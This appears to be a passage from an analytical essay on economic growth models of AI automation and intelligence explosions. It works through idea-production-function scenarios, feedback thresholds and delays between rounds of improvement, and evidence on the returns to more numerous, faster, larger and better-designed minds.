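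To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with a λ of 1 and a β of 3, like the one for the US economy. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. If the pattern of the past seventy years continues, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with steady growth. If machines instead improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

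The paper is preliminary. In May 2026, about a month after that version, Jones presented new simulations in which growth in the fast scenario reached 13 percent by 2040.

In the long run, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3 percent of tasks always need people, it ends up at 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks. Yet when they run the slow scenario with and without full automation, the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. A forecaster therefore could not use ordinary growth figures to tell which of the two futures to expect.

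The slow scenario is also closer to an explosion than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti derive a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

feedback = (people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If feedback is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With people improving by 0.5 percent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 percent, a σ of 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, feedback is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 brings it to 1.3. Even without an explosion, growth in the slow scenario would eventually settle at about 19 percent a year if the share of tasks needing people kept shrinking towards zero. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect a slow start, but a poor reason to expect growth to stay moderate permanently.

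Economists who agree that AI will not transform growth still disagree about how much growth it will add over the next decade. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points.

### Growth once output can buy workers

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu consider what happens after AI can replace workers in most or all tasks. Like Davidson, they set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year and give three ways AI could cause it.

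One is that research and production reinforce each other. When output can buy workers as well as machines, almost every input can grow together. Growth then accelerates if

λ ÷ β + k > 1

where k measures how strongly output responds to a proportional increase in everything the economy can accumulate. Estimates for the US economy put λ ÷ β at about 0.32, so k only has to exceed 0.68. Inputs that no one can produce, such as land, could therefore have a substantial role without preventing the acceleration. However, the calculation holds k constant. If land is a strong complement to everything else, extra machines eventually add almost nothing, k falls towards zero and the acceleration stops.

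Another route needs no technical progress at all. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

One estimate, based on a rough figure for how much computing the human brain does, puts the cost of an AI worker at $15,000. At that price, the economy would have to invest about 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have often done. But the $15,000 covers only computing. If each worker also needed a $50,000 robot body, the required share would rise to about 56 percent. Physical work is therefore a weak link here too, because robot bodies would raise the cost of each worker.

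The third route is a burst of automation within a few years, which a ceiling on output does not rule out.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to these arguments and judge none of them decisive. The objections include regulation, scarce inputs, the difficulty of making AI systems behave as intended, and customers' preference for goods and services from people. Regulation could hold growth back, but this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics who appeal to physical limits or scarce inputs rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

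Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. Several objections remain credible, and the models describe economies unlike any that economists have tested them on. The pair's caution is justified, particularly since Jones and Tonetti have now supplied the kind of calculation the pair found missing. But in that calculation, growth is limited mainly while some tasks still need people, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu start from the point at which few or none do.

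GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, is meant to cover the transition between the two. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The resulting computing power determines what share of tasks AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are also complements in GATE, but it assumes that enough computing power would automate all of them, so weak links can delay explosive growth but not prevent it. The forecast depends heavily on how much computing power full automation would take, which nobody knows. Erdil and Besiroglu also helped build GATE, so its results are not independent support for their review.

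### Whether better minds could raise the ceiling

In the worked example, output can't exceed 2.5 times X, where X is the supply of everything other than cognition. Once cognition is abundant, output can grow only as fast as X does. How much growth better minds could cause therefore depends on how fast they could increase X, which the weak-link argument doesn't establish.

Inventors have often increased the share of tasks that are automated. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which people first did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On their figures, researchers with ordinary brains removed enough weak links to raise the automated share from a third to four-fifths in about seventy years. Better minds might do this faster, which would raise the automation rate in the feedback formula. Increasing that rate from 1.7 percent to 4 percent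 raises feedback from about 1 to 2, which accounts for most of the difference between the two scenarios. Jones and Tonetti take both rates from past industries, so neither scenario shows how quickly redesigned minds could automate work.

Physical work is the most important case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ will stop mattering once robots can do whatever people do. The post predicts such robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It rightly points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But its main evidence, that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, comes from cognitive work. Self-driving cars suggest a slower timetable. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran its 2005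 race for driverless vehicles.

In an economy of robots, σ would still determine how much a shortage of energy, minerals or land held back output. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a limit after 2030. Cleverer engineers can find new sources of energy and use less land, but they still have to build the equipment, and scientists may have to wait for instruments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists computing power and data among the possible limits on AI research itself.

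Some limits might remain no matter what better minds invent. A patient with dementia may want a person for company at night, and sports fans may not pay to watch robots. Better minds can't remove a weak link that exists because customers want a human being. If people came to spend most of their money on such services, measured growth could slow again even as factories, laboratories and power plants became vastly more productive.

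### Abilities beyond the human range

Jones and Tonetti's list includes only tasks that people could in principle perform and that businesses already needed decades ago. In the model, a machine's productivity at any of these tasks can grow without limit, which covers extreme speed and skill, but the machine can't do a kind of work that people have never done. New methods count only as higher productivity at an old task. Jones and Tonetti left out new tasks because, when all tasks are complements, adding one creates another possible weak link and can lower output. Their alternative version, in which people invent new kinds of goods, gave many of the same predictions.

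Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations also treat AI systems as replacements for human workers. In them, $15,000 buys a system that does the same work as one person, and growth explodes because the economy can buy so many of these systems. They name the economic value of superhuman abilities as one of the main uncertainties in their forecast. In effect, these are copy-only models with different assumptions about how much of the economy the copies can run.

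A redesigned mind that only thought faster or more accurately about existing tasks would soon reach the weak-link ceiling. One that could get around scarce inputs in ways human engineers would miss would change the forecast much more. An early sign of this would be a large fall in the cost of a robot that can do most physical work. Engineers can measure that cost, and such a fall would weaken the constraint that the moderate forecasts depend on most.

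## One growth model under four assumptions about minds

Putting different assumptions about research input into the idea production function shows how much each assumption about minds matters:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

In every run below, λ is 1 and β is 3, in line with Bloom and colleagues' work on how much harder ideas have become to find. Technology (A) and research input (R) both start at 1. In all but one variant, δ is 0.0133, so the original researchers improve technology by 1.33 percent a year. The numbers are illustrative. Growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 100 percent for a whole year would multiply technology by about 2.7.

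### Fixed minds and copied minds

Suppose minds stay as they are and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. The extra researchers push the growth rate of technology up, and rising difficulty pushes it down. The two effects cancel when λ times the growth of research input (n) equals β times the growth of technology (g):

λ × n = β × g, so g = λ × n ÷ β

With these values, g is 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33 percent a year. Technology doubles every 52 years, and each doubling takes eight times as many researchers as the one before. If the workforce stopped growing, technology would rise by only 71 percent in the next century, and growth would fall to 0.27 percent a year by the end of it.

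Applied to Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips, where research effort grew by about 6.7 percent a year and β is 0.2, the formula gives growth of about 34 percent a year. That is a doubling roughly every two years, as in Moore's law. (This doesn't test the formula, because the estimate of β comes from the same figures.)

Now suppose that people can copy researchers, and that the number of copies grows by 40 percent a year. The formula gives eventual growth of 13.3 percent a year, ten times as fast as before. The growth rate takes about five and a half years to get halfway there and eleven years to reach 12 percent, then levels off, much like one of Hanson's growth modes.

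These figures are for technology, and output could grow faster. If the copies also did the economy's ordinary work, and machines and buildings kept pace, output would grow by about 53 percent a year (the sum of 40 and 13), well above the 30 percent that Davidson used to define explosive growth. Copying unchanged minds could thus meet his definition without the growth rate rising indefinitely.

### A thousandfold speed-up

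In the next run, every researcher starts thinking a thousand times as fast overnight, and research input then stays constant. Technology at first grows by 1,333 percent a year. To see how long this lasts, it helps to rewrite the equation in terms of accumulated research, as Tadepalli does. When λ is 1, each unit of research adds the same amount to A^β, so with t in years:

A³ = 1 + 40 × t

The 40 is 3 × 0.0133 × 1,000. Technology doubles when A³ reaches 8, which takes 7 ÷ 40 of a year, or about nine weeks. The second doubling takes 17 months, the third 11 years, and the fourth 90 years.

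In the economy with fast researchers, technology reaches ten times its starting level after about 25 years. It is then a thousand times as hard to improve, which exactly cancels the speed-up, so growth is back at 1.33 percent and still falling. Technology in the economy of growing copies overtakes it sooner, after about 23 years. Technology in an economy of ordinary people whose numbers grow by 4 percent a year would also overtake it, but only after about 228 years.

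If the number of fast researchers also kept growing by 4 percent a year, technology would stay about ten times as high as without the speed-up, but its growth rate would still settle at 1.33 percent. A single improvement raises the growth rate only temporarily, as with schooling in Jones's illustration.

### Minds that improve with technology

The last run gives researchers a share in what they discover. Their number and speed stay constant, but their quality rises with technology as A^η, where η (eta) measures how strongly quality responds. Substituting this for R gives:

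growth rate of A = starting growth rate × A^(λη − β)

Growth slows as technology advances if λη is below β, stays constant if the two are equal, and accelerates without limit only if λη is greater than β.

With a λ of 1 and a β of 3, η has to be more than 3, so each doubling of technology must make researchers more than eight times as productive. If η is 2, researchers become four times as productive with each doubling. That would be an extraordinary improvement in minds, but technology would still gain only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth would fall, as in Philippon's additive pattern.

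The condition is that doubling all the research done so far must more than double research input. Shulman's model of emulated researchers has the same condition, and Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* applies it to AI. Here, doubling past research also doubles A³, which multiplies research input by 2^(η÷3). That is more than 2 only when η is more than 3. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the same threshold as r > 1, where r is λη ÷ β in the notation here. Estimates of r for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

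The model also gives a date. Call the excess x, meaning λη − β. A 1 percent rise in technology then raises the growth rate by x percent, so the growth rate g follows:

dg/dt = x × g²

The solution is g = g₀ ÷ (1 − x × g₀ × t), where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Growth becomes infinite when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero:

blow-up time = 1 ÷ (g₀ × (λη − β))

If η is 3.5, the excess is 0.5 and each doubling of technology makes researchers about eleven times as productive. The blow-up then comes after 150 years if technology is initially growing by 1.33 percent a year, and after 2 years if it is initially growing by 100 percent a year.

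| Assumption about minds | Technology doubles after | Rises tenfold after | Rises a thousandfold after | Growth eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, numbers growing 4% a year | 52 years | 173 years | 518 years | stays at 1.33% |
| Copied, numbers growing 40% a year | 11 years | 23 years | 58 years | levels off at 13.3% |
| A thousand times as fast, numbers constant | 9 weeks | 25 years | 25 million years | falls towards zero |
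| Improving with technology, from 1.33% growth | 44 years | 103 years | 145 years | infinite at 150 years |
| Improving with technology, from 100% growth | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months | infinite at 2 years |

Of the one-off gain, the steadily growing input and the feedback loop, only the loop can produce an explosion in this model. Early growth is a poor guide to which of them is at work. The one-off gain raises growth the most at first, but the effect fades. With the slower of the two loops, growth looks unremarkable for decades, reaching 2 percent after 50 years and 4 percent after 100.

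The assumptions also interact. A thousandfold speed-up can bring an explosion forward, though it can't cause one. In the 150-year loop, it multiplies the starting growth rate by a thousand and cuts the blow-up time to about eight weeks. A loop below the threshold still amplifies growth from other causes. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and η is 2.7, technology growth settles at 4 ÷ (3 − 2.7), or 13.3 percent a year, the same rate as with rapid copying and no feedback.

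Copying unchanged minds can also create the loop if progress leads to more copies, as in Shulman's and Solomonoff's models. In the run above, the number of copies grows at a fixed 40 percent regardless of what the researchers discover.

### Feedback between fields

So far the model has had one kind of technology, but researchers in one field use what other fields produce. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of such fields. In this model, automating research strengthens two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research, and money can buy machine researchers much faster than human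 ones. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

Loops that are too weak separately can pass the threshold together. Suppose there are two fields, software and chips, each with a λ of 1 and a β of 3. Progress in a field raises its own research input with an exponent of 1.5, half of the 3 needed for an explosion. Progress in the other field adds 1, making 2.5, and growth still fades. If machines do the research, a fixed share of output pays for them, and output doubles whenever both technologies double, this adds another 1. The total is then 3.5, and the two fields advance exactly as in the 150-year run.

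Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and only 5 percent of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough. The general condition is more useful than this result because it shows that measuring one field alone cannot rule out an explosion. The six-year figure depends on the calibration and on the assumption that improvements can pass through the feedback loop ever more quickly, which strongly affects any such date.

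### The time it takes to go round the loop

The blow-up formula assumes that researchers benefit from every discovery instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when they have to wait. Ord compares the process to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. In AI research, it might be months or years.

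If the generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period. Each round adds a finite amount, so technology can't become infinite by any particular date, however fast the gains grow. For that to happen, two conditions must hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity.

Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Yudkowsky's 36-month calculation works the same way. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year, and so on, also get shorter, but they have no finite total, so even bigger gains per round can't produce unlimited growth in a finite time. If the rounds shorten fast enough to have a finite total, even gains that shrink towards zero can produce it, provided the gains add up to infinity.

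Suppose technology again starts by growing 100 percent a year, with an η of 3.5, but developers can upgrade the researchers only every three months. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take that long or longer. Technology then rises about 7-fold in two years, the time it took to reach infinity without the delay, and about 44-fold in three years. Growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

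Ord also finds this kind of growth, faster than exponential but without a singularity, in the continuous model. It occurs if the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of A, which could happen if each researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. This is a narrow case between steady growth and a singularity in the continuous model, but it becomes the normal result of a strong loop once rounds have a minimum length.

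He thinks research rounds very likely have a minimum length, and sketches how an explosion might then proceed. Growth is exponential while people do the research, and speeds up as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a faster exponential rate, assuming each round brings the same percentage gain. Eventually technology approaches a ceiling and levels off.

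No finite stretch of data can show whether a blow-up will occur, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. If growth rose from 10 percent one month to 20 and then 30 percent in the following months, many forecasters would suspect a singularity, but technology would remain finite at every date if that pattern continued. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how close the rounds are to a minimum length.

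Ord's result is a strong objection to blow-up dates but a much weaker one to forecasts of very fast growth. A 44-fold rise in three years is finite but would still transform an economy. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### What the model leaves out

The runs keep λ constant however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible when automation multiplies their number enormously, because a research problem splits into only so many useful parts. The article still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion. Even a constant λ changes the runs considerably if it is lower. With λ at 0.75, growth falls to 1 percent with fixed minds and 10 percent with copies, and an explosion requires η above 4. With the thousandfold speed-up,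 technology takes about a year to double instead of nine weeks, and 140 years to rise tenfold. The speed-up figures may be too pessimistic, since a faster researcher does not duplicate a colleague's work.

The right β for the design of minds is just as uncertain. If it were 0.2, the value measured for chips, η would only have to exceed 0.2. Researchers who became 15 percent more productive with each doubling of technology would meet that condition.

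The model also adds all research into one total. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements instead, and finds that an explosion then has to pass two thresholds. AI systems must get more research out of each unit of computing power fast enough, which is the condition λη > β again. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough:

λμ > (1 − σ) × β

μ (mu) measures how quickly that share shrinks as technology advances, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With λ = 1, β = 3 and σ = 0.5, μ must exceed 1.5, so each doubling of technology must cut the remaining human share by almost two-thirds. Exceeding one threshold by a wide margin doesn't help if the other isn't met. Even this version leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which might run short however good the researchers are.

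None of the four runs has a ceiling. Ord lists several possible ones, from the physical limits of silicon chips to a shortage of training data, and notes that an explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence. What A measures also matters. If A were the average time a system works between mistakes, it would become infinite once the system stopped making them, even if the system were otherwise unremarkable.

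Many recent models define A as efficiency, the amount of AI research that a given amount of computing power can do. This avoids measuring intelligence, but Ord points out that the model then describes a "labour explosion", in which the supply of research work soars but the kind of work stays the same. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on becoming more intelligent, and says that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled. Redesign enters the runs above only through η, which is set outside the model.

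## What is known about the returns to more, faster, larger and better-designed minds

The growth model took η, the response of researchers' quality to better technology, as given. Estimating it requires knowing how much more research gets done when minds become more numerous, faster, larger or better designed. Yudkowsky ranked quality first and number last but gave no figures, and nobody has measured all four on one scale. The available evidence comes from sources as varied as a chess game, laboratory opening hours, fossils and tests of AI models.

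### More minds

Economists disagree about the value of the duplication parameter, λ. It is hard to estimate partly because the usual data can't separate duplicated work from rising difficulty, which β measures. Research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold while density kept doubling at a steady rate. That fits a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, which would mean that no work was duplicated but chips got steadily harder to improve. It fits a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1 equally well, with more duplication and less added difficulty. If copying doubled the number of chip researchers overnight, the rate of progress would at first double with a λ of 1, but rise by only 41 percent with a λ of 0.5.

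Yudkowsky suspects that extra scientists add very little. Far more scientists worked between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, yet he saw no greater change in the later period, though he admits he knows most fields only from a great distance. Problems may have become harder, or discoveries may have had to wait for earlier ones, and either would also slow down AIs doing research. But he gives more weight to human failings that machines might not share, such as scientists who cling to an old theory until they retire and funders who can't tell which scientists are good.

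His most vivid example is the chess game that the champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a World Team, in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, another master advised it, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. He still won, after four months and 62 moves, even though the voters had about 5,000 times as much total brain capacity as he did.

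The game is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to his thoughts. Most of the voters were also too weak at chess to contribute much. They could communicate only by talking, so a player who had analysed a position deeply could not pass that understanding on in full to a hundred others, as copies of a machine might be able to. The game shows that a large crowd can gain surprisingly little from its size when its members differ in skill and have to agree on every move, but it is little evidence of how well five thousand copies of Kasparov would have played.

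The economist Phil Trammell considers copies directly in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. The number of researchers a field can use at once depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning tools for dividing up work and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

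If these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, extra researchers keep their value and the standard models hold. If the tools improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

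Each AI copy would start with everything the original knew, so it would not need the years of schooling that a human recruit does. But it would also share the original's blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually, but calls their current lack of variety a severe limitation.

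He also says researchers have barely studied how well such teams scale. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This could separate the effects of duplication and rising difficulty, which is not possible with the historical data for chips.

### Faster minds

Yudkowsky thinks much research has to be done in sequence. Inventors could not have developed the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many of them had been working. In 2013, Intel was spending about 17 percent of its sales on research. Yudkowsky notes that it could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily, to try to release new chips twice as fast. He takes its decision not to as a sign that its most valuable discoveries had to build on one another.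 Shulman suggested instead that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Either way, when each discovery depends on the last, making researchers faster can speed up progress even if adding more of them can't.

The usual objection is that fast thinkers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky answers that most laboratories close overnight. If a laboratory shuts so that its staff can sleep, its progress must depend more on their thinking than on its instruments. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. Doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts might achieve little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. The objection hardly applies to theoretical mathematicians, who need almost no equipment.

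This is good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would help in most fields, but we can't extrapolate from it to a thousandfold speed-up. A laboratory that is open for eight hours a day could use its instruments at most three times as much. Beyond that, its researchers would have to wait for instrument time, as astronomers do for telescopes. Some experiments already run overnight, so in some laboratories the possible increase is smaller.

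A simple calculation shows how waiting limits the gain. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 days, 80 of them thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If she thinks ten times as fast, she finishes in 28 days. If she thinks a thousand times as fast, she gets through the 80 days of thought in two hours, but the project still takes just over 20 days. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

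Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and s is how many times faster the researcher thinks.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The limit can move because a fast thinker has time to plan more carefully. If the researcher in the example did ten times as much thinking, it would still take her less than a day. If the extra planning let her skip half the experiments, she would finish in about 11 days, roughly nine times as fast as before her thinking sped up. Yudkowsky adds that once instruments become the main constraint, people will invest in making them faster. He concedes that building instruments takes longer than rewriting software, so waiting could still slow an intelligence explosion.

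### The slow-corporation thought experiment

For the feedback loop in AI, the waiting time that matters is in AI research, where experiments need large numbers of chips. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland suggested imagining an AI company with too little time and too few staff, because few people have useful intuitions about researchers who think fifty times as fast as we do. They described three companies with the same total amount of computing, each equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

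| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | As at a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents one whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people, so they do fifty years of work in one year.

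Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If switching from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp helps about as much as switching to SlowCorp hurts, automation would make algorithms improve at least ten times as fast, and his best guess is about twenty. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why slower researchers would hurt today's companies so much when faster ones would help so little. Aliens who thought fifty times as slowly as people could run the same thought experiment about us, and they would be wrong to assume that research could go no faster than theirs.

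Greenblatt and Lifland considered why the two steps might differ. One reason is that large teams duplicate more work, so they compared making the workforce fifty times larger with making it only five times smaller. These changes have effects of about the same size if λ is 0.7 for the smaller teams and 0.3 for the larger ones, but both values are assumed rather than measured.

Another possible reason is that labour and computing power work like land and water in growing wheat. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times as much water does not help. Greenblatt doubts that AI research is so finely balanced, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful.

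In the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations*, a commenter objected that this growth is the wrong test, because progress may be limited by the number of experiments on models close to the largest size, which did not grow ten-million-fold. The commenter added that researchers might never have developed reasoning models through experiments on models as small as GPT-2, no matter how many they ran. A reply suggested that automated researchers could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. The company would train with perhaps a thousandth of the compute, a loss equivalent to a bit over four years of progress in algorithms, but much faster research might make up for it.

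A different commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. It would fail largely because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have learned to train models in a day and to automate much of the routine work. AutomatedCorp would benefit from having more time and more people, but the harm SlowCorp suffers from unfamiliar conditions implies no matching benefit for AutomatedCorp. The commenter could not guess how fast a well-adapted SlowCorp would be, and I doubt anyone can, so the argument loses most of the intuition it relies on.

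By the waiting formula, if thinking fifty times as fast were the only change, progress would reach the guessed twentyfold speedup only if waiting took up about 3 percent of the original time. For a tenfold speedup, the share would be about 8 percent. If waiting took up a larger share, the extra staff and higher quality would have to make up the difference by getting more out of each experiment.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected something similar. They thought computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that abundant AI labour could design better experiments and run more of them at small scale. Their estimates suggest that overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. This range is wide and, like Greenblatt's figure, rests on judgement. The thought experiment also changes speed, number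 and quality together, so it can't show which matters most.

### Larger brains

Comparing human and chimpanzee brains can't isolate the effect of size, because human brains are four times as large but also work differently. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an ape's brain fourfold were enough to make a human, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner.

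Comparing people with one another comes closer to holding the design constant. In 2013 Yudkowsky cited a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and measured intelligence, which means that brain size statistically accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in measured intelligence. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score four or five IQ points higher. This may overstate the effect of size, since the correlation could partly reflect childhood nutrition.

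Human brains also vary in size only within a narrow range. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than average, so an increase of that size doesn't automatically produce a superhuman mind. But correlations with brain size among ordinary people can't show what a brain four times the normal size would do, because nobody has one.

Yudkowsky infers a little more from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. When mutations made our ancestors' brains more efficient, natural selection could have favoured smaller brains that did the same work for less food. Brains grew instead, so the extra tissue must have been worth the energy it used. Better design can therefore make size more valuable, just as people sometimes spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient.

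However, natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving children, whether or not they lead to discoveries. Von Neumann, for example, had only one child. We also don't know why human brains stopped growing. The difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads may have set a limit, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, which suggests that human brains could have grown somewhat larger. Yudkowsky himself says he knows relatively little about the returns to brain size.

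### Better-designed brains

The main historical evidence about design comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection kept improving our ancestors' brains without needing ever more time. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each step had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years. He adds that natural selection never became better at designing brains, whereas researchers who improve their own minds would. He therefore expects self-improvement to accelerate.

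Nobody can measure how much intelligence each step added. If the second added only a tenth as much as the first, brains were becoming much harder to improve. Yudkowsky can only point to tools, campfires, brain sizes and throats suited to speech, which seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress. Time is also a poor measure of how much selection each step took, because selection for cleverness probably became much more intense once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting one another.

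He answers the second point with a result from population genetics. If a new mutation gives its carriers an advantage of s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes:

number of generations = 2 × ln(N) ÷ s

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 875 generations if it does. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had fallen steeply, the evolution of better brains would have almost stopped.

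This shows that mutations kept bringing large gains in reproduction, which need not mean large gains in ability. If the slightly cleverer of two rivals wins the mate, a tiny gain in ability can lead to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could have this effect, and that a machine working on a scientific problem wouldn't benefit in the same way. He still thinks that finding diminishing returns in the fossil record requires a strained reading. But the size of the effect is unknown, so the fossil record is consistent with diminishing returns.

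A different worry is that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would see it in our history even if it were extraordinarily rare. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a crowd of lockpickers, each trying to open five locks in five hours, when every lock takes at least ten hours on average. The few who succeed will have been lucky with all five. Looking back, they could not tell a lock that usually takes ten hours from one that usually takes a hundred.

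He argues that the time between apes and humans is too short, compared with the history of life, to contain a hidden step of this kind. One could easily have occurred earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards. Such a step need not be hard for engineers, who can easily make some things that evolution hardly ever produced, such as a freely turning wheel.

Even on Yudkowsky's reading, the fossils are evidence that minds did not become drastically harder to improve on the way to the human level, but they can't show what happens beyond it.

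### Language, numbers and accumulated culture

A rival explanation attributes human achievements much less to individual brains and more to shared knowledge. No single person could build a Moon rocket, but people managed it together because many generations had added to a common stock of knowledge, first through speech and later through writing and printing. That stock grew enormously over the last few thousand years, while brains hardly changed. On this account, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to pass on most of what they learned. A species can cross it only once, so a mind better designed than ours might gain nothing comparable.

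Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence", which can mean either a person's own mental abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Different views about how closely the two are related lead to two simple models of growth.

In one model, intelligence and the ability to achieve goals are almost the same thing. Human thought is therefore by far the main bottleneck to progress, and once machines surpass it, the economy could double in months or weeks. In the other model, achieving goals also depends on scientific instruments, mines, factories, energy and institutions. People have used tools to make better tools for centuries, so a gradual kind of self-improvement is already under way. On this view, machines that think better than people remove one bottleneck among many, and growth continues at roughly its usual pace.

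The second model fits the past well, since computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic for decades without causing a growth explosion. But people still had to decide what to calculate, so someone who favors the first model can accept this history and still expect a different result once machines make those decisions too.

Yudkowsky thinks that shared knowledge is not enough to explain human success, because accumulated culture needs brains that can absorb it. He expects that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also argues that culture and brains work together, so it may make no sense to ask what share of human success is due to each.

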